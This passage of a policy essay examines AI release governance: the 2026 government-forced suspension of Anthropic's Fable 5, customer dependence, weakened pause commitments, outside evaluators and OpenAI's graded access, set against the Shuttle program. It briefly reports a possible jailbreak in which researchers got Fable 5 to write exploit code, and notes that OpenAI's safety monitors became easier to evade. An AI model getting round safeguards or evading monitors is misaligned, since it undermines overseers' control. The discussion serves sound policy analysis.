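OpenAI controlled every step of Astra's release, but in June 2026 the US government forced its rival Anthropic to withdraw two new models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model for selected organisations, and switched both off three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had applied export controls with immediate effect, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

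The Commerce Department thus ordered a partial ban, but Anthropic could comply only by imposing a complete one. The complete ban took effect quickly. Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 every minute. The model answered just before 6:58 pm California time but was unavailable at 6:59, when he received an error message with a recommendation to use the older Opus 4.8.

The government cited national security and a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Anthropic disputed this and thought the order came from a misunderstanding. A timeline on the personal blog baquir.is-a.dev traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The blog's account fits the official reason, but a personal blog is weak evidence of the government's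 motives.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it (some reports count 18, to the lifting of the order). *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) says it returned with new safeguards. Agentpedia (2026), a less reliable source, says coding requests flagged by Anthropic's filters now go to Opus 4.8. If so, access to Fable 5 is more finely graded than it was at launch, since a weaker model answers the riskiest requests.

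No outside body had this kind of power over the Shuttle before Challenger. But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety review, because they divided users by nationality and a working exploit is equally dangerous in American and foreign hands. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to demand the legal justification, and researchers signed open letters asking for the model back. Two months later, OpenAI rolled out a model that it had itself rated Critical, and the government did not force it offline in the same way. If the government stops one release over a possible jailbreak and lets the other proceed, it needs to explain why so that developers can learn from the decisions.

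The suspension also showed how soon customers come to depend on a model. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was suspended. After it returned, Anthropic was short of computing capacity and planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that customers objected and Anthropic put off the change. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that its more expensive plans would include Fable 5. Willison attributes this mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

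That dispute was about money rather than safety, but the same customers would resist a withdrawal on safety grounds. They were better placed than the Shuttle's customers, because they could switch to Opus 4.8 or a rival's model the same evening. Switching gets harder once a model is part of other products, and Microsoft already offers GPT-6.2 in its office software and GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers.

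### Who else could stop a release

Some companies have promised to stop themselves. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 drops that commitment when Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the market to less careful ones. But the condition releases Anthropic from its promise just when competition is strongest. When three companies released flagship models within ten days in November 2026, probably none of them had a significant lead. The same condition would have released NASA from such a promise, because it feared losing Shuttle customers to Ariane.

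On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such access can be useful. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NASA's outside safety panel did much less, and apparently never looked at the booster joint. But access does not give evaluators a veto, and an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to use what influence it has.

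Legal duties to test AI models fall short of an independent audit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and document the results, but they can do the testing themselves. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for independent evaluators, unless a developer has looked for one and failed to find one. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of large online platforms such as X, but not of AI models as such.

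Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. None of these arrangements gives an independent safety body routine authority over a release, the kind of authority the Columbia investigators admired in the Navy's submarine program. The Fable 5 order had the force of law, but no safety body issued it.

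### Whether the grades change the judgement

Graded access is useful because a single status hides differences. NASA's 1982 declaration covered both the Shuttle's well-tested software and its poorly understood boosters. OpenAI could decide that Astra was ready to write spreadsheets but not to give every customer help with attacking browsers. It could also start with a few organisations, learn from them and widen access later. GPT-6.1 shows that wider access is not automatic, and the tighter limits on GPT-6.2 show that access can narrow while the model improves. NASA's declaration had no intermediate levels, and the agency's later caution about the booster joint never restricted who could fly.

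A critic can accept all of this and still think OpenAI made the same premature judgement in several smaller steps. At each step the company used its own tests to decide that its safeguards were good enough, and each decision made the next one seem like a small change. General access to Astra followed within days of the first release, which left little time to learn from the early customers. By the end of November, a Critical model was an ordinary part of a paid subscription. The safeguards had improved in some ways by then, but the monitors had become easier to evade.

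OpenAI's framework also grades models on a narrow set of dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. A chatbot that makes a few users' mental illness worse could rank low on all three and go to everyone at once. According to Interia, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in October 2026 with a new interface available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. For harms that build up across a large population, a release of that size is more like the 1982 declaration than Astra's graded release is.

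The first reading fits the cyberattack risk better, because OpenAI measured the danger, restricted the functions that cause it, and once refused to go ahead. The second is stronger on monitoring, where OpenAI has reported two declines in a row and released both models. Before its next release, OpenAI could weaken that objection by publishing the rate of monitor evasion above which it would withhold a model.
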